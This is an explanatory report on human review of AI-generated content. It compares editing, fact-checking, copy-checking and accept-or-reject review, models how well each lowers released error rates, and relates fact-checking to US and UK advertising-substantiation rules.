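# Human review of AI-generated content: from copy-checking to accept-or-reject, and what each form guarantees

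## What human review of AI-generated content is, and the forms it takes

Human review of AI-generated content means having a person check text, images, designs or computer code from an AI system before an organisation publishes or uses it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about AI in policing, describes human review, validation or approval as the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes work. The draft is the output as it reaches the reviewer, whatever its medium. In human-in-the-loop review, a person must act on the draft before anyone releases or uses it.

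Human review of AI-generated content can mean correcting the content or only accepting or rejecting it, as two invented but ordinary cases show. An editor checks AI-written marketing copy for a kettle against the manufacturer's product sheet. She corrects the capacity from 1.7 litres to 1.5, removes a claim about energy use that the sheet doesn't support, and sends the text to the web team. The owner of a small T-shirt shop, who has no design training, reviews AI-made prints that he can accept or reject but not edit. He cannot tell by looking whether a print resembles a registered trademark or whether its finest lines will print clearly. Both businesses can truthfully say that they keep a human in the loop, but customers who relied on that statement would be relying on very different checks.

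### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines "human in the loop" broadly, as an approach in which people actively take part in operating a system by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. The term is broad because it draws on three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it is a person who authorises a consequential action. In machine learning, the humans are people whose interactions with a system are used to train it further.

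People review AI-generated content either to help train a model or to decide whether to release a particular output. Only the second kind is covered here, such as deciding whether a product description goes on a website. In the first kind, someone might compare two chatbot answers so that a developer can train on the preference. This affects what the model produces later, on average, and neither answer ever has to be published. A single click can serve both purposes. For example, a design platform may store a shop owner's rejections of AI-generated prints and train its next model on them. Future prints might improve, but the training doesn't withdraw a print that the owner has already wrongly accepted for sale.

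In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They use this definition because most regulators think in those terms, but they criticise it because people also shape such systems at many other points. The narrow definition is still the useful one for asking what a review shows about one released item, because it separates a person in the loop from a person "on the loop", who oversees the whole process.

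*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) combines reviewers in the loop with supervisors on the loop in a design for adapting healthcare instructions to patients with conditions such as cognitive impairment or low vision. When automated signals cannot establish that a text is safe and accessible, a reviewer checks whether it keeps the meaning of the original, whether its safety-relevant claims are consistent with the facts and whether the intended patient could understand it. The reviewer then approves it, rejects it or asks for specific revisions. Supervisors monitor how often texts need human review and where failures cluster. A supervisor may find that instructions for several drugs go wrong more often than instructions for one, without having read any individual patient's instructions.

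Open-source software projects use the phrase more strictly. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 88 of 118 project policies on AI require a human in the loop, meaning that the contributor who submits the code must review it, understand it and be able to explain it. The policy of one project, uv, calls for a human "who understands the work produced by AI" and bars autonomous agents. The T-shirt shop's arrangement does not require such understanding, and the phrase "human in the loop" alone does not imply it.

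### The forms of review, from most power to least

Post-editing, a term from translation, gives the reviewer the most power to change the text. The post-editor revises a machine-made draft until it meets a stated standard, and may rewrite every sentence. The definition includes a standard because a text that a colleague only has to understand needs much less work than one that a publisher will print.

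Fact-checking means comparing each claim in a draft with evidence outside it. The fact-checker corrects or removes the claims that fail and usually leaves the rest alone. The editor did this with the kettle. Her check was only as reliable as the product sheet, so if the manufacturer had misprinted the capacity, she would have introduced an error despite checking carefully.

Copy-checking means correcting language, style and consistency, using only what is on the page. A copy-checker would notice a kettle that holds 1.7 litres in the headline and 1.5 in the table, because the figures conflict. If the copy wrongly gave 1.7 throughout, a copy-checker could not detect the error, however carefully they read. Finding it would take fact-checking, which compares the copy with outside evidence. In many offices one editor does both in a single pass, so "an editor reviewed it" doesn't specify which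 checks took place.

When reviewers choose among candidates, they receive several drafts for the same purpose and pick one. They cannot repair a draft, but they may avoid a fault by picking a draft that lacks it, if the drafts differ on that point. They also need the option of rejecting every draft, or the process will release something even when all the drafts are poor. Tools often combine choosing with editing. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes software for writing acceptance criteria, the conditions that a program must meet before a client accepts it. The reviewer can compare several models' output, inspect the background material that the system retrieved, select or revise a candidate, and then explicitly submit the result.

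In accept-or-reject review, the person can pass or block a draft but cannot change it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes set-ups that range from trivial monitoring, through a single endpoint action, to involved interaction, and the shop owner's two buttons amount to the second of these. A reviewer who can send a draft back with instructions has somewhat more influence, though each new draft needs its own review. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found novice software engineering students sending work back in this way when they refined their prompts. It contrasts this with direct editing, which gives the student control of the work, because refining a prompt leaves the AI system as the producer.

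Reviewers can have even less power. The consultancy BCG notes that some organisations may have a policy requiring users to accept the AI's output, in which case users are reading the output but hardly reviewing it.

### Older work on people who supervise machines

Engineers have ranked systems by how they divide control between person and machine for almost fifty years. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the idea in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observing that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Their model distinguishes the stages at which a machine can help: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an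 action and carrying the action out. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this work forward to the SAE levels of driving automation and to a five-level scale for AI agents, which Feng and colleagues set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). On the scale for AI agents, a human "collaborator" may freely modify the agent's work and take it over at any point. An "approver" is involved only when the agent fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission, and the paper lists meaningless approvals as an open design problem at this level.

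*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why human approval might lose its meaning. Writing about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge argued that a designer who automates everything that can be automated leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks. A prominent one is monitoring, which people do badly. She cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log did not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty, she argued, is that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is inadequate to the task, the human monitor has no adequate basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

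Only part of this applies to reviewing content. A reviewer of drafts sees a new item each time and can usually pause, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly. The deeper difficulty applies whenever the reviewer could not have judged the matter unaided, as with the shop owner and the trademark. Bainbridge also wrote that it was no longer enough to divide work by listing what people and machines each do best. Forty years later, Crootof and colleagues found policymakers still relying on such lists, adding a human wherever they worried about an algorithm's weakness. The researchers named this habit the "MABA-MABA trap", from "men are better at, machines are better at".

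### Power, knowledge and the share of drafts looked at

A scale of control shows who may do what, but not whether the reviewer knows the subject or how many items they look at. Reviewers with the same power to edit can differ in both.

BCG recommends that a skilled claims adjuster review the output of AI systems that insurers use to process claims, including repair estimates. If the adjuster can only approve or reject an estimate, she can block one that prices a replacement door where a repair would do, but she can't correct it, even if she knows the right figure. The students in *Beyond Correctness*, by contrast, were novices who could freely change, question, redirect or discard the AI system's work. *Beyond Correctness* treats this as a richer kind of oversight than approval or rejection, which seems right as a description of what the students could do. Their changes may not have improved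 the work, though, since a novice who is free to edit can also break something that was sound.

The share of AI-generated content that people review also varies widely. In the 2025 edition of McKinsey's *The state of AI*, 27 percent of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said that employees review all the content it creates before use. A similar proportion said that employees check 20 percent of it or less. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how thorough the checks are.

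Coverage and thoroughness compete for the same hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the constraint as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. The ratio C/(V × L) gives the coverage. If an AI system writes 400 product descriptions a day and a proper check takes six minutes, the work needs 40 hours. Two editors with seven hours each supply 14, for a coverage of 0.35. They can check 140 descriptions properly and leave 260 unread, or give each description about two minutes. Naito developed the inequality for patent offices, courts and peer review, and describes it as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity, but a shop with a fixed staff faces the same arithmetic.

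### "A person reviewed it, so it is sound"

People put a human in the loop for many reasons. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role, among them correcting errors, justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects and providing someone to hold accountable. A reviewer can fill the accountability role without finding a single fault. To support a guarantee, meaning a statement about the released content that follows from the review step under stated conditions, the review has to satisfy more. The inference from "a person reviewed it" to "it is sound" needs five premises:

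1. The reviewer saw this item.
2. The reviewer could recognise the fault.
3. The reviewer looked closely enough to do so.
4. The reviewer had the power to fix the fault or stop the item.
5. What the organisation released is what the reviewer reviewed.

The list is this report's own way of comparing the forms of review and does not come from any standard or statute. It has to be applied to each fault separately. The kettle editor could recognise a wrong capacity because she had the product sheet, but she could not have recognised a slogan that a competitor had already registered. Most of the premises are also matters of degree, so it takes some calculation to work out how a review step affects the error rate.

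An organisation that checks only a sample of its drafts cannot claim that a reviewer saw the rest. It may still learn something about its drafts in general, as a supervisor on the loop does.

A reviewer's ability to recognise a fault depends partly on knowledge and partly on the available evidence. No reviewer can judge some faults by looking at the draft, such as a machine part's lack of strength or a print's likeness to a registered trademark. Research would reveal other faults, but the reviewer has no time to do it. BCG observes that generative systems often supply no supporting evidence, so reviewers must either look things up and lose the time the system saved, or accept whatever seems generally right.

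*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* extends this point into an objection to any human review of general-purpose AI. With a narrow tool, the paper argues, the person receives a score of known accuracy and decides whether it makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose system automates the person's own analysis, so it saves labour only to the extent that oversight relaxes. The strength of this objection depends on how much work checking takes compared with doing the task. It is persuasive for an intelligence summary whose reviewer would have to reread the whole case file, but weaker for the kettle, where comparing a dozen facts with a product sheet takes less time than writing the copy.

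A reviewer who could find a fault may still not look for it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. A log entry reading "approved" doesn't show which kind took place. *LAAF* reports repeated warnings that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently enough. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it, can have the same effect.

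A post-editor can correct a fault, and the shop owner can at least block it. But formal power to act may not be enough if using it takes too much work. BCG describes workplaces where a reviewer who objects must go through tedious administrative steps to prove the machine wrong. It also describes systems with no way to flag a wrong answer.

Content can change between the reviewer's approval and its release to the public, which is easy to overlook. After the editor approves the kettle copy, another program may shorten it for a mobile page and drop the word "not". The design platform may redraw an accepted print at a higher resolution and alter its lettering. The requirements tool in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* offers partial protection, because the reviewer submits a final result and the system records the events that led to it. An organisation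 can then compare the released version with the approved one, but the record only helps if somebody does this.

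## How much a review step lowers the error rate

The effect of accept-or-reject review depends on three numbers. Let q be the share of drafts that are faulty when they reach the reviewer. The catch rate, s, is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer recognises as faulty. The false-rejection rate, f, is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer blocks.

Suppose that the T-shirt shop's AI system produces 1,000 prints and that 100 of them are faulty, so q is 10 percent. The owner catches 35 percent of the faulty prints, which means that he blocks 35 and passes 65. He also blocks 5 percent of the 900 sound prints, perhaps because he mistakes a deliberate texture for a smudge, and passes the other 855. The shop then sells 920 designs, of which 65, or about 7.1 percent, contain an escaped error, meaning one that is still present after review. In general, the faulty share of what an organisation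 releases is

q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

The faulty share is the number of faulty drafts that pass divided by the number of all drafts that pass. If the review caught 90 percent of the faulty prints, only 10 of them would pass, along with the same 855 sound ones, and the faulty share would fall to about 1.2 percent.

False rejections matter much less to the error rate. If the owner caught 35 percent of the faults and never blocked a sound print, 6.7 percent of the released prints would be faulty. If he also blocked one sound print in five, the rate would rise to 8.3 percent, because there would be fewer sound prints in the total but the same 65 faulty ones. If he blocked prints at random, s would equal f and the formula would reduce to q, so he would discard prints without lowering the error rate.

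The number of rejections is a poor guide to the catch rate. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) gives the share of items that a fallible inspector classifies as defective, which is sq + f(1 − q) in the notation used here. For the owner with the 35 percent catch rate, this share is 8 percent. That is close to the actual share of faulty prints, about 10 percent, even though 45 of the 80 prints he blocked were sound and 65 faulty ones are on sale.

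Quality engineers worked on this problem long before anyone reviewed AI output. A doctoral dissertation, *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), criticized the traditional assumption in inspection schemes that inspectors make no mistakes, despite considerable evidence that most inspection is error-prone. Case, Bennett and Schmidt derived formulas for the quality of outgoing goods under nine inspection policies, allowing for both missed faults and false rejections.

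### When the reviewer can edit

An editor can save a faulty draft, so the calculation needs two more numbers. Let r be the probability that she successfully repairs a fault she has caught, and i the probability that she damages a draft that was sound, for instance by "correcting" a right figure from an outdated product sheet. If she releases everything after editing, the faulty share is

q(1 − sr) + (1 − q)i

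Suppose the 1,000 drafts and the 35 percent catch rate stay the same, but r is 95 percent and i is 1 percent. The reviewer catches 35 of the 100 faulty drafts and repairs about 33, which leaves 67 faulty. She also introduces errors into 9 of the 900 sound drafts. About 76 of the 1,000 released drafts are then faulty, or 7.6 percent.

| Review of 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty | Catch rate | Released | Faulty share of releases | Sound items released |
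|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | 10% | 900 |
| Accept or reject | 35% | 920 | 7.1% | 855 |
| Accept or reject | 90% | 865 | 1.2% | 855 |
| Editing | 35% | 1,000 | 7.6% | 924 |
| Editing | 90% | 1,000 | 2.4% | 976 |

The catch rate has the largest effect in both halves of the table. An editor with a 35 percent catch rate who repaired every fault she caught and never damaged anything would still release 6.5 percent faulty drafts, about one point better than before. Raising her catch rate to 90 percent, without improving her repairs, lowers the figure to 2.4 percent. Editing doesn't reduce the error rate among released items any more than accept-or-reject review does, and at a high catch rate it does slightly worse, because failed repairs and new damage are released too. Its main benefit is that it saves drafts an accept-or-reject reviewer would have discarded, which at the 90 percent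 catch rate yields about 120 more sound items from the same batch.

Editing can also raise the error rate. It lowers the rate only if it repairs more faults than it introduces, that is, if qsr is greater than (1 − q)i. For the editor who catches 35 percent of faults, the two are equal when about 2.9 percent of drafts are faulty. Below that share, her editing raises the error rate.

In the editing formula the catch rate and the repair rate appear only as a product, so halving either has the same effect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation study of errors in US food-assistance payments, shows this symmetry when an AI system catches errors and a person repairs them. Both steps succeed 80 percent of the time in the base case. When people review only the cases that the AI system flags, 17 jurisdictions reach the target error rate if either figure drops to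 60 percent, and 21 reach it if either rises to 100 percent. The simulation also separates detectable errors from kinds that the AI system cannot detect, which remain uncorrected even if it catches every detectable one. A human catch rate also averages over kinds of error that differ in how often they are caught. The shop owner, with an overall catch rate of 35 percent, might catch most misspelt slogans and no trademark conflicts.

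A repair rate of 95 percent is plausible for a kettle's capacity, which the editor can copy from a sheet, but the rate can be far lower on hard tasks. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, assume that a worker who detects an AI error redoes the task with the same chance of success as without AI. They illustrate this with one clinician from a diagnostic dataset who, working alone, matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of 38 cases, compared with 36.8 percent for the AI system. Under that assumption, about 35 percent of cases would still be wrong even if the clinician caught every AI error. Huang and colleagues also infer that this clinician caught 9 percent of the AI's errors, based on the 39.5 percent result with AI assistance. That estimate deserves little weight, because the assisted result is only one case better than the AI's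 alone, and they present the exercise as an illustration rather than a validation.

Both formulas treat a draft as either faulty or sound, which hides a difference between rejecting and editing when a draft contains several errors. Suppose a long article has three errors and the reviewer has a 35 percent chance of noticing each, independently of the others. A reviewer who can reject the article needs to notice only one error to block it, which happens 73 percent of the time. An editor who fixes only what she notices has about a 4 percent chance of releasing a clean article, because she has to find all three errors. She can make up much of the difference by sending the whole article back for a proper check when she finds one.

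### How long to check

So far we have treated the catch rate as a fixed property of the reviewer. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* describes this as the typical assumption in models of factory inspection, which hold the inspector's performance constant regardless of the quality of incoming goods. But people who review drafts can decide how long to look, and a sensible reviewer would look longer at drafts from an unreliable system.

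Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the average time needed to find a fault that is there. With k at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63 percent of faults in the first five minutes, 86 percent in ten and 95 percent in fifteen. Each further five minutes turns up the same proportion of a shrinking remainder. A fault that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that the reviewer misses costs c minutes later on, and somebody else often pays them. The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is therefore

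V + q[s(V)R + (1 − s(V))c]

A longer check increases the first term and reduces the second. At the very start, a minute of checking saves q(c − R)/k minutes of later trouble on average. Checking pays only if that saving exceeds the minute spent, which happens when q is above a break-even error rate of

q₀ = k/(c − R)

Above that rate, the saving per minute shrinks as the check goes on, in proportion to exp(−V/k). The reviewer should stop when one more minute saves only one minute, and solving for that point gives the optimal checking time:

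V* = k ln(q/q₀)

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so a missed fault takes ten hours to undo. The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10 percent of drafts are faulty, but less than one minute if 1 percent are.

By the search formula, in 12 minutes the reviewer catches about 92 percent of the faults in the worse system's drafts, and in under a minute about 15 percent of the faults in the better system's. Either way, about 0.85 percent of drafts go out with a fault. This is the break-even rate, and the released error rate stays there as long as checking is worth the time, because a reviewer who knows the system's error rate checks for less time as the system improves. Once fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts are faulty before review, the reviewer should stop checking, and further improvement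 in the system then lowers the released error rate.

While checking is still worthwhile, releasing fewer faults requires a lower break-even rate. Making faults twice as quick to find would halve k and lower the rate to about 0.42 percent. At q = 10 percent, it would also cut the checking time from about 12 minutes to 8. The rate also falls when missed faults waste more time, provided that the reviewer bears the loss. If the company loses 600 minutes to missed faults but only 60 of those fall on the editor, her own break-even rate is 5/50, or 10 percent. When the system gets one draft in ten wrong, she therefore gains nothing by checking, although the company would want her to check for 12 minutes.

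Huang and colleagues study this mismatch between worker and employer using similar detection curves. In their model, a more capable AI system can lower the quality of some people's work. A worker who verifies poorly and used to do the task unaided may find a better system just good enough to hand the task to without checking the output. If the worker would have succeeded 75 percent of the time and the system succeeds 65 percent, the employer's success rate on that task falls by ten percentage points, even though the worker chose rationally. A better system may therefore fail to improve released work even when reviewers are rational.

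Lijo's result also holds only if the reviewer estimates the error rate, q, accurately. Suppose that 10 percent of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes that 1 percent are. The reviewer then spends under a minute on each draft and lets a fault through in about 8.5 percent of them, ten times the rate with an accurate estimate. This saves about 12 minutes of review time per draft, but counting the harm from the extra faults turns the saving into a net loss equivalent to about 33 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor wastes about 7 minutes on unnecessary checking, so it does much less harm here than underestimating it.

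### What the checking model leaves out

The formulas rest on strong assumptions: each draft has at most one fault that matters, the chance of missing it falls exponentially with checking time, repairs always work, and the reviewer commits to a checking time in advance and minimises total cost, including the cost to others. Lijo reports that with two other detection curves, the optimal time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the released error rate changes as the model improves. If the reviewer stops at the first fault instead of reading on, the released rate is 0.60 percent when 30 percent of drafts are faulty and 0.84 percent when 2 percent are, so it rises slightly as the model improves. The finding about misplaced trust holds for any detection curve, provided that the other assumptions hold. A reviewer who overrates the system checks no longer than a calibrated one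 and lets through at least as many faults.

In an exponential search, more time always finds more errors, so it is a poor model of a finite checklist. Once the editor has compared all twelve of the kettle's facts with the product sheet, there is nothing left to check, and the released error rate can fall well below the break-even rate. No amount of looking, however, reveals a hidden property such as a trademark conflict. The shop owner's k for such a conflict is effectively infinite, so under the model he should spend no time looking for one and should find some other safeguard.

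Lijo is an independent researcher who works on an AI software product. The core result of his model is the simplest case of the search theory that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s, and Lijo claims only the application to AI as new. He has tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers but has collected no data on people. The prediction that the released error rate stays flat as models improve is still untested.

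Diminishing returns also matter for the two editors who had 14 hours for 400 product descriptions. With k at 5 minutes, spending six minutes on each of 140 descriptions would catch about 70 percent of the faults in those, or 24 percent of the faults in the whole batch. Spending about two minutes on every description would catch 34 percent. But if an editor needs the first two minutes to find and open the right product sheet, the two-minute checks would catch almost nothing, and it would be better to spend six minutes each on fewer descriptions.

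### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer misses 65 percent of faulty drafts, two might seem certain to miss only 65 percent of 65 percent, or about 42 percent. Maisano and colleagues multiply miss rates in this way for items that are released only if every inspector passes them. They specify that the inspectors work independently and blind, without knowing one another's verdicts. In general,

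P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor equals the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate only if the faults the first reviewer missed are no harder for the second to catch than faults in general, and often they are harder. Suppose that half of the 100 faulty prints have visible defects, which each reviewer catches 70 percent of the time, and half have trademark conflicts, which neither can detect. Each reviewer's overall catch rate is still 35 percent. The first misses 15 visible defects and all 50 conflicts. The second, who doesn't see the first's decisions, finds most of those 15 defects but none of the conflicts, so together they miss about 55 faulty prints instead of 42. Adding more reviewers with the same knowledge would never bring that number below 50, because they would all lack the information needed to detect the conflicts.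 Adding a reviewer who could search a trademark register would help far more than adding another who is good at spotting visible defects.

Knowing about the first review weakens the second in another way. In Lijo's model, a first reviewer who checks for the optimal time leaves an error rate equal to the break-even rate. A second reviewer who knows this and has the same costs should not check at all, so two signatures can represent only one check even if neither reviewer is lazy.

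Maisano and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which inspections by two operators in sequence improved the detection of rare visual defects, so a second review can be worthwhile. It also adds false rejections. If each reviewer blocks 5 percent of sound drafts and either can block a draft, two of them block nearly 10 percent. Maisano and colleagues found that requiring unanimous approval made sampling plans excessively severe unless inspectors made very few errors, and that majority voting was more robust. However, majority voting raises the catch rate only when each reviewer already catches more than half of the faults. Three independent reviewers who each catch 35 percent will catch only 28 percent by majority, because two must notice the same fault.

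### Checking only a sample

An organisation that cannot read everything can read a random sample to estimate how often its drafts are faulty. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the probability that 300 randomly chosen drafts would all be sound is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So if all 300 are sound, the organisation can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is at most about 1 percent. One faulty draft among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6 percent. When a sample has no faults, the rule of three gives the upper bound as roughly 3/n, where n is the sample size. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30, to remind surgeons who reported operations without complications that complications could still occur.

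By the same arithmetic, Lijo calculates that a company would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors before it could be confident that its system's error rate was under 0.85 percent, the rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile. The bound covers only drafts of the same kind from the same system. Three hundred error-free kettle descriptions don't support any claim about descriptions of baby monitors, and the count has to start again with each new version of the model. Even with an error rate just under 1 percent, 10,000 unread descriptions could contain nearly 100 faulty ones.

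A "clean" sample also has to be free of faults, not just one in which the reviewer found none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone faced with zero reported events to ask how thorough the methods of detection were. If a reviewer catches a share s of faulty drafts and finds none in n drafts, q multiplied by s is probably below 3/n, so the error rate q is probably below 3/(ns). If the reviewer catches 35 percent, 300 drafts without a detected fault bound the error rate at about 2.9 percent instead of 1 percent. For a trademark conflict that the reviewer cannot recognise, s is zero and a sample of any size with no detected faults gives no bound.

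Reviewing the outputs most likely to be wrong, unlike reviewing a random sample, can reduce errors directly. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI systems on six kinds of financial document work and calculated how much output a person would have to inspect to keep errors within 1 percent. When a system did not state its confidence, a reviewer would have had no basis for skipping any answers. When it had to cite sources and state its confidence, inspecting the least confident 49 percent of answers was enough in 17 of 20 configurations, on cases not used to set the threshold. Ahuja, also an independent researcher, computed these shares from scored output and did not observe reviewers at work, so they don't account for errors a person would miss in the answers they inspect. The method also depends on stated confidence being informative, and for summaries of real fund documents it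 separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

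## Copy-checking and fact-checking by editors

How many faults an editor catches depends first on the evidence she has. A copy-checker needs only the draft, but a fact-checker also needs outside sources, such as a product sheet, a transcript or a test report. An editor who is given neither sources nor time to find them can only copy-check, even if her manager calls it a fact-check.

### One advertisement, checked both ways

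The product, the advertisement and the product sheet in this example are all invented. A retailer asks an AI system for copy to sell a small fan heater and receives this:

> Takes the chill off in minuets. Heats a room 30 percent faster than the leading rival. Five-year warranty. Winner of the 2025 Nordic Home Comfort Award. Only 22 centimetres tall, so it fits under any desk.

The manufacturer's product sheet lists a heating time of nine minutes for a small room, a three-year warranty and a height of 22 centimetres. It also includes a warning to keep the heater at least one metre from furniture and fabric, but contains nothing about rival products or awards.

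A copy-checker corrects "minuets" to "minutes". A simple spelling checker would miss the mistake because "minuets" is also a word, but a careful reader can see it without outside evidence. Nothing else on the page is visibly wrong. She may doubt an award mentioned in the text and write a query in the margin, but she doesn't have the evidence to answer it.

A fact-checker with the product sheet confirms the heating time and changes the warranty to three years. The comparison is harder to check because the sheet gives a time for this heater only. She needs to know which product "the leading rival" is, and she needs results from a test of both heaters under the same conditions. If the manufacturer can't supply them, she cuts the sentence. She then searches for the award and finds no organiser and no list of winners. This doesn't prove that the award doesn't exist, but she should still cut the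 claim because it has no support.

The fact-checker approves the claim about the desk, because the heater is 22 centimetres tall and most desks leave far more room than that. The corrected advertisement therefore still suggests putting the heater where the manufacturer warns against it, even though the fact-checker has verified every sentence left in it.

She misses the warning because she took her list of things to verify from the advertisement, so the list can't include anything the AI system left out. To find the warning, she has to go through the product sheet and ask whether a customer who read only the advertisement would need to know each item. This takes more judgement than comparing figures, since a short advertisement omits nearly everything on the sheet. It also fails if the manufacturer forgot to put the warning on the sheet.

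| Fault in the advertisement | Copy-check | Claim-by-claim fact-check | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minuets" | Finds it | May find it in passing | The page itself |
| Five-year warranty | Misses it | Finds it | Product sheet |
| "30 percent faster" | Misses it | Finds no support | Test of both heaters |
| Untraceable award | Can only query it | Finds no support | Organiser's list of winners |
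| Missing safety warning | Misses it | Misses it | Product sheet, compared item by item with the advertisement |

### The fact-checking procedure

Fact-checking a draft takes five steps.

1. **List the claims.** The checker marks everything in the draft that could be false, including names, figures, dates, quotations and comparisons. One sentence may hold several claims. "Winner of the 2025 Nordic Home Comfort Award" implies that the award exists, that this heater won it and that it did so in 2025.
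2. **Find the source of each claim.** The source has to be independent of the AI system. An AI summary of a report is another draft, and checking an article against it only shows that the two agree.
3. **Compare the claim with the source.** Figures need the same units and conditions, and quotations have to match word for word. A paraphrase inside quotation marks is a fault even if the speaker would agree with it.
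4. **Correct or cut.** The checker corrects a claim that the source contradicts and cuts one for which she can find no source.
5. **Record the result.** The record names the claim, the source and its date, the outcome and the checker.

Somebody should then copy-check the corrected text, because a hurried correction can leave "a three-years warranty" behind.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the newspaper publisher Mediahuis Ireland, summarised reports with AI tools and wrote blog posts from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of failures kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, found quotes he could not verify in 15 of 53 posts. One of the people misquoted wrote *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Vandermeersch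 had decades of experience as an editor, but checking his posts against the summaries would not have exposed the invented quotes, because the summaries contained them too.

### What advertising regulators require

The Federal Trade Commission enforces advertising law in the United States. Its 1984 policy statement requires advertisers and their agencies to have a "reasonable basis" for objective claims, express or implied, before an advertisement runs (FTC, 1984). The evidence required depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests it claims to have.

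For the heater, a precise figure such as 30 percent suggests to a reasonable reader that somebody measured it, so the manufacturer's general confidence in its product would be weak support. The FTC's *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* applies the same standard to comparisons as to other claims and opposes industry codes that hold comparisons to a higher one. Claims about a product's safety features face a stricter test, and under the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* an advertiser needs competent and reliable scientific evidence for them. If the AI system had added that the heater switches itself off safely when it tips over, finding the same sentence on the product sheet might not be enough.

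In Britain, marketers must hold documentary evidence for claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective before they submit the material for publication, according to the Advertising Standards Authority's *The CAP Code Misleading advertising*. A product manager's assurance over the phone doesn't meet that requirement. The code also bars marketers from implying that an opinion is an objective claim, so if "30 percent faster" fails a fact-check, rewording it as "we think nothing heats faster" could still mislead. Clearcast, the company that vets British television commercials, asks for comprehensive and well-organised evidence in its guidance, *NOG 3. Misleading Advertising*. A marketing team that records its fact-checks as it goes will already have most of that evidence.

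Under the FTC statement, a firm needs a reasonable basis for an advertising claim before the advertisement runs. Evidence gathered afterward does not absolve a firm that had no such basis, although the agency may consider that evidence when deciding whether to bring a case. So even if an AI-written claim turns out to be true, an advertiser that first finds support for it in an audit a month after publication has not met the requirement.

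Regulators also look for omissions, which a claim-by-claim check misses. The ASA rules for broadcast advertising forbid misleading the audience by omitting significant limitations and qualifications. In the United States, FTC guidance for health-related products likewise describes a deceptive advertisement as one with a material misrepresentation or omission that is likely to mislead. Whether the missing heater warning counts as such an omission would depend on the details of the case, but the one-metre clearance is hard to dismiss as a minor detail when the advertisement recommends putting the heater under a desk.

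The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* states that everyone directly involved in marketing a health product, not only the manufacturer, should check that the marketing claims have adequate support. An agency editor who corrects only the grammar of an AI-written supplement advertisement has not made this check.

### Three Norwegian news organisations

Fact-checking takes longer than copy-checking, and the extra time could cancel out the time an AI system saves. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations what their human checks cost, and none had measured it. Trattner is a professor of information science at the University of Bergen, where he directs a research centre on media technology. He discloses that two of the organisations, Schibsted Media and its regional daily Bergens Tidende, help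 fund the centre, and that he is preparing a grant application with the third, the small local paper Fjell-Ljom.

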